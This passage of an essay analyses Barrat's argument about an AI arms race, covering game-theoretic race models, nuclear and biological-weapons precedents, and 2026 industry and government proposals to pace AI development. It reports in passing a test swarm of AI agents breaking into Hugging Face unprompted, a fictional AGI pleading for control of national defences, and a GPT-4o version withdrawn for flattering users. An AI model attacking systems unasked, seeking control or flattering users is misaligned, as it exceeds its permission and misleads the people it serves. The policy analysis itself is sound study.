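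Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, avoid that result by giving two states only two choices. Each can pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. If the states are level, the loser gets nothing and the stronger side nearly always wins, their formulas give the following results:

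- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to copy what it expects the other to do.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

As Baum suggests, a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if the state thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing to catch up. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

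The outcome depends largely on whether competitors face an all-or-nothing choice or can reduce safety a little at a time. A treaty offers a choice close to all-or-nothing, while companies competing over release dates can cut one week of testing and then another. But gradual choices need not lead to disaster either. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms can change speed at any moment. Only racing is stable when danger is low, firms may race or hold back when it is intermediate, and only holding back is stable when it is high.

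Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in the middle position, which they call a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but neither wants to hold back alone. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so even quite poor inspections could be enough. But this threshold depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two. A government that expected ASI to obey it would find 9 more realistic.

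They also give an example that shows the limit of Baum's point. Suppose Washington believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI if it builds one. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Washington will then build the ASI, even though it has no interest in human extinction.

Barrat would probably reply to Baum that people act on the danger they perceive, and that they perceive too little of it. He blamed this on normalcy bias and researchers' dependence on DARPA contracts. In the opening story of his book, the makers of the Busy Child never programmed it to be friendly because "it just seemed harmless". Roussel and colleagues agree that perceived danger is what matters, but they cite polls and official statements as signs that concern is growing. Shulman and Armstrong add that the states with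 the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk are the most likely to take the lead. Average opinion could therefore become much more cautious without slowing the leading competitor.

### Two critics of the book

Barrat explains other people's calm as a bias, and John accuses him of confirmation bias in return. John calls the book a "rhetorical tract", citing phrases such as "if we make it that far" and "if by some fluke we avoid an intelligence explosion". He has a point about the tone, because the book assumes its conclusion long before the end. But John agrees that AI could be disastrous and that others would keep building it if we stopped. Barrat uses this premise as a warning, but it can also be a reason to race, and John concludes from it that "we have no choice but to continue" and to lead the discussion of machine ethics.

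Kenneth Silber, who writes the blog Quicksilber, accepts that companies and nations have strong incentives to develop AI quickly rather than safely, but he doubts the forecast. He argues, in effect, that a detailed model of a brain might not think, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. He adds that nobody knows how to program consciousness. Neither doubt weakens the argument about competition much, because that argument requires only that rivals expect the machine to be powerful, whether or not it is conscious.

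Doubts like Silber's could even slow a race. Roussel and colleagues find that states are readier to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build ASI. Doubling the uncertainty in the example above lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. The number they change measures how unpredictable the winner is, which is not quite the same as doubt that anyone will win. Still, if they are right, Barrat's book gives competitors reasons both to race and to pause, since he argues that ASI is close and that it may kill them.

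### What earlier technologies suggest

Berke points out that people also made terrifying predictions about nuclear weapons and space travel. She credits cooperation, technical limits and safeguards with preventing those outcomes. The nuclear record partly supports her. The main nonproliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

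The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima, when the superpowers already had thousands of bombs. If Barrat is right about the speed of an intelligence explosion, nobody would have that long. The Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and decided that this was extremely unlikely. As Shulman and Armstrong note, the episode is therefore weak evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a real risk of global catastrophe.

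Rivals have sometimes helped each other with safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the sharing of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, so a state loses little by giving them to its enemy. It might also lose little by sharing AI safety methods, unless they made the rival's system more capable.

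Barrat cites the Asilomar conference as a precedent for the conference he proposes. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments. In their letter, reproduced in NIH's *Session I Keynote Baltimore* (2022), they also called for an international meeting and admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". About 150 people, most of them scientists according to a history by Katja Grace, came to the meeting in February 1975. Researchers in a competitive field did stop before anyone had been hurt, so Barrat's critics could use the example against him as easily as he uses it to support his proposal.

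The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The pause lasted months, the field was small, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, did not yet exist. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the organiser of a reunion held 25 years later reports that participants agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because its organisers limited the discussion to safety. Hurlbut, in *Taking responsibility* (2025), thinks the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. That idea fits Barrat's race poorly, because the people who would have to halt their work answer to investors and generals.

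The organisers left out biological warfare, among other subjects. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. From about 1973, Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, employed tens of thousands of people and tried to use the new genetics to make germs more dangerous. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

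The convention had no inspectors, and inspectors might have struggled anyway, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on research into why arms control is rare, argue that treaties work best when military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not used throughout the economy. Otherwise an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also exposes other secrets. They think AI in general does not meet these conditions but a project to build ASI could. That seems optimistic now that companies train their most capable models for ordinary customers, in the same kind of data centres they use to serve those customers.

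The Soviet programme shows that a state will cheat on a ban it has signed, even at some risk to its own people. But the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and did not go back to them, even after Sverdlovsk led it to suspect the Soviets of cheating. It could hold back because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state could not rely on that deterrent if it suspected its rival of building an ASI able to disarm it.

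## Later arguments about an AI race, and what happened by 2026

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, connected arms races with machines that escape human control before Barrat did. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that military rivalry would create growing pressure to let robotic weapons act on their own, and that this pressure would be hard to resist. He thought the profits from automation created similar pressure. I. J. Good wrote his gloomy note about international competition in 1998. According to the blurb on Warwick's book, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years, a prediction that proved too early. John Durant, reviewing the book in the New Statesman, wondered why Warwick kept doing cybernetics research if he believed his own thesis.

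Warwick's arms race is over autonomous weapons, but Barrat's is over a general intelligence that the first to build it could use to stop everyone else. Much of the later argument is about whether the first builder could do that.

### Whether the race must be won

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay urging the American government to organise something like a Manhattan Project and reach superintelligence before China. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, repeats much of this argument. Both men stress the size of the lead. If China were only three to six months behind, the United States might have to rush from AGI to ASI, but with a lead of one or two years it could proceed carefully.

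That agrees with the formal race model, in which a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. But a country that uses a one-year lead for a year of testing ends up level with its rival and has to decide again whether to hurry.

Zweibelson shares Barrat's worry about how a race affects the people in it. He writes that fear of a Chinese victory could lead democracies into "irresponsible and high-risk behaviors", and that the prospect of enormous profits tempts nearly every AI company to rush ahead. His article opens with a story set in 2030, in which an American AGI begs for control of the country's defences and insists that nothing else can stop China's AGI. Once it has control, the two systems destroy each other and almost all advanced technology within about a day. The superintelligence in Barrat's fable can make the mice a similar offer. Zweibelson relies mostly on Aschenbrenner,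 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who discuss many of the same ideas, so the likeness doesn't show that he borrowed from Barrat.

Zweibelson says that a nuclear-armed state about to lose the AGI race might attack first, but his advice could make such an attack more likely. He wants secrecy around AGI research, along with export controls and sanctions, so that China cannot catch up. If China could not see American progress and expected to lose everything, it would have good reason to panic.

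Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on that kind of reaction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state trying to win the race would provoke its rivals into sabotage, first through cyberattacks and perhaps later through strikes on data centres. Since each major power could sabotage the others, none could safely try to win. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction".

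They agree with Barrat that superintelligence could give one state power over all the others, and that the state might lose control of the machine. But they think rivalry can hold states back as well as drive them on. The standoff they envision works only if states can see each other's projects, so hidden laboratories like those Barrat described would undermine it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers on such questions, written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, James Fearon, doubts that the winner would gain that much. He argues that AGI will not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody can test such an attack in advance and the defender can use decoys or disconnect its systems. If he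 is right, a state could finish second in the race and survive. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could bomb a rival's AI project because it feared a first strike, even if that strike would never have worked.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that there is little evidence that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and that talk of such a race could help to start one. Barrat also thought that competitors would act on guesses about each other, but his book is an example of the talk that Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises. Barrat meant the fable of the mice and the cats as a warning, but an official could read it as a reason to start first.

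### Whether speed or secrecy is the danger

Of the Perry World House contributors, Sarah Kreps comes closest to defending the race. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed and may assume the worst. Getting through that period faster would, in her view, leave less time for mistakes, provided governments could follow each other's progress through published test results, known computing power and similar signs. She also expects AGI to help leaders predict how an opponent would react to actions such as a blockade.

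Kreps agrees with Barrat about secrecy but not about speed. The weak point in her argument is that she assumes transparency. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival does not. The rivalry that makes states hurry also gives them a reason to hide what they have.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy until 2024, thinks the speed is the problem. He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had written policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage grants that companies had also become better at testing. But if that explained all of the hurry, they would have fixed more known faults before release, yet OpenAI had recently had to withdraw a version of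 GPT-4o that flattered its users. This evidence that competition reduces caution is more direct than Barrat's remark about DARPA contractors.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so racing could shorten the period of uncertainty by many years. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, a faster race could never have shortened that period by much.

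Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also doubt that ordinary arms control can work while military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government customers and keep access to rich markets. Barrat had also wanted companies to join the body he modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Vaynman and Volpe suggest why they might.

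### What Barrat says now

Barrat published his second book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in September 2025. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the book, he writes that technology companies and governments are racing to build AGI, and that the winner could control whole industries worldwide and dictate terms to its rivals. He does not mention DARPA. In its review of the book, Publishers Weekly quotes his admission that he doesn't "think we're going to make it" and complains that he gives little space to other points of view.

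Barrat was blunter in a WXXI interview on 12 May 2026, *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, where he said he "got really wrong" who would be first to build AGI. He said he had expected it to be the NSA or another part of the government, because the NSA had a secret budget of $50 billion and most of today's AI companies did not exist. That figure is close to the 2013 budget for all American intelligence agencies combined, and the NSA's share was about $11 billion. Barrat is also a little hard on himself, since he had already put profit ahead of defence as a motive in 2013.

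Barrat now mostly blames companies and no longer stresses DARPA, which did not come up in his interview with WXXI. In it, he said that "the rich guys have bought the regulators" and that people like Sam Altman of OpenAI have a foot on the gas pedal. He still objects to letting the army turn AI into weapons, and called the use of AI for targeting in Gaza and Iran tragic. But he now describes the armed forces as reckless users of AI and no longer expects them to build AGI first.

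His remedy has changed even more. According to Bailey, Barrat's first book dismissed relinquishing AI as infeasible. In 2026, he said "let's just unplug it" and wanted to stop everything until an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency could send inspectors into AI facilities. He had not mentioned inspectors in 2013. He overstated the agency's powers, since it inspects nuclear material but national regulators license the power plants.

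A listener named David objected that China and Russia would keep developing AI if Americans stopped, and that intelligence services would do so even under a treaty. Barrat had once made much the same argument against relinquishment. He now replied that he hoped China also wanted to survive, and that the two countries would cooperate once they were frightened enough. Seth Baum had expressed a similar hope in his review of Barrat's first book.

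Barrat thought only a "chastening accident", a phrase he took from the ethicist Wendell Wallach, might frighten people enough. He didn't expect one, because he thought an accident with AI would more likely kill us than teach us anything.

### The calls for restraint in 2026

Something like a chastening accident happened two months later, in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

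Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next AI, which is how Good's intelligence explosion would begin. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which hurt nobody and did little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

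Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. It is a sensible answer to the secrecy that worried Barrat, because rivals that cannot see into a laboratory could at least hear from the evaluators inside it. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with countries such as China. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products.

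Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would benefit from a limit that kept every company in its place.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline them. He said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

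Liability could make a company more careful about ordinary harm. It works less well for the disasters that Amodei describes, because damages are paid only afterwards and no company could pay for a ruined internet, let alone the death of a population. Telling only one company to slow down also doesn't solve Barrat's problem, since its rivals might overtake it.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on what the administration called "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according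 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

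The essay also challenges Barrat's view of competition. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This mechanism is believable, though the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from the story. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also wants a law, which implies that competition for staff and customers won't make every company careful enough.

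On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, which also wanted limits, replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

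Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is plausible for audits and evaluators, because a rich company can pay for them more easily than a new one can. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would most hurt whichever company had just built the strongest model, and that could well be Anthropic.

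### Whether anyone slowed down

As of 5 December 2026, no American law limited how fast a company could develop AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's stricter product liability rules, which cover software and were due to apply from 9 December, do not limit the pace of development either.

Anthropic had already slowed itself a little by adopting a 14-day version of the proposed waiting period internally, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. That is about a fifth of what Amodei wants the law to require, which may indicate how much delay he thinks Anthropic can manage alone. The government had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research in one narrow area, cryptography.

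Barrat predicted that people who knew the danger would keep building anyway, so his theory is consistent with AI executives voicing worry in public and asking for a law while they train the next model. It would be evidence against his theory if a leading company gave up an advantage it could have kept and its rivals slowed down too, or if they all kept obeying a limit after it began to cost them money. An agreement with China that let each side check on the other would be stronger evidence against it. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

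Barrat's argument would gain support if Anthropic dropped its waiting period because a competitor had overtaken it, or if companies that now favour limits fought them once a bill was close to passing. The failure of a bill alone would not be enough. Sacks opposes a system of approval and thinks the fears are exaggerated. If Congress rejected a bill because it agreed with him, competition might have had little to do with the outcome.

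Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a law limiting AI development, but it could not bind laboratories in China. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and support for a limit on those terms would probably end if the United States lost that lead.
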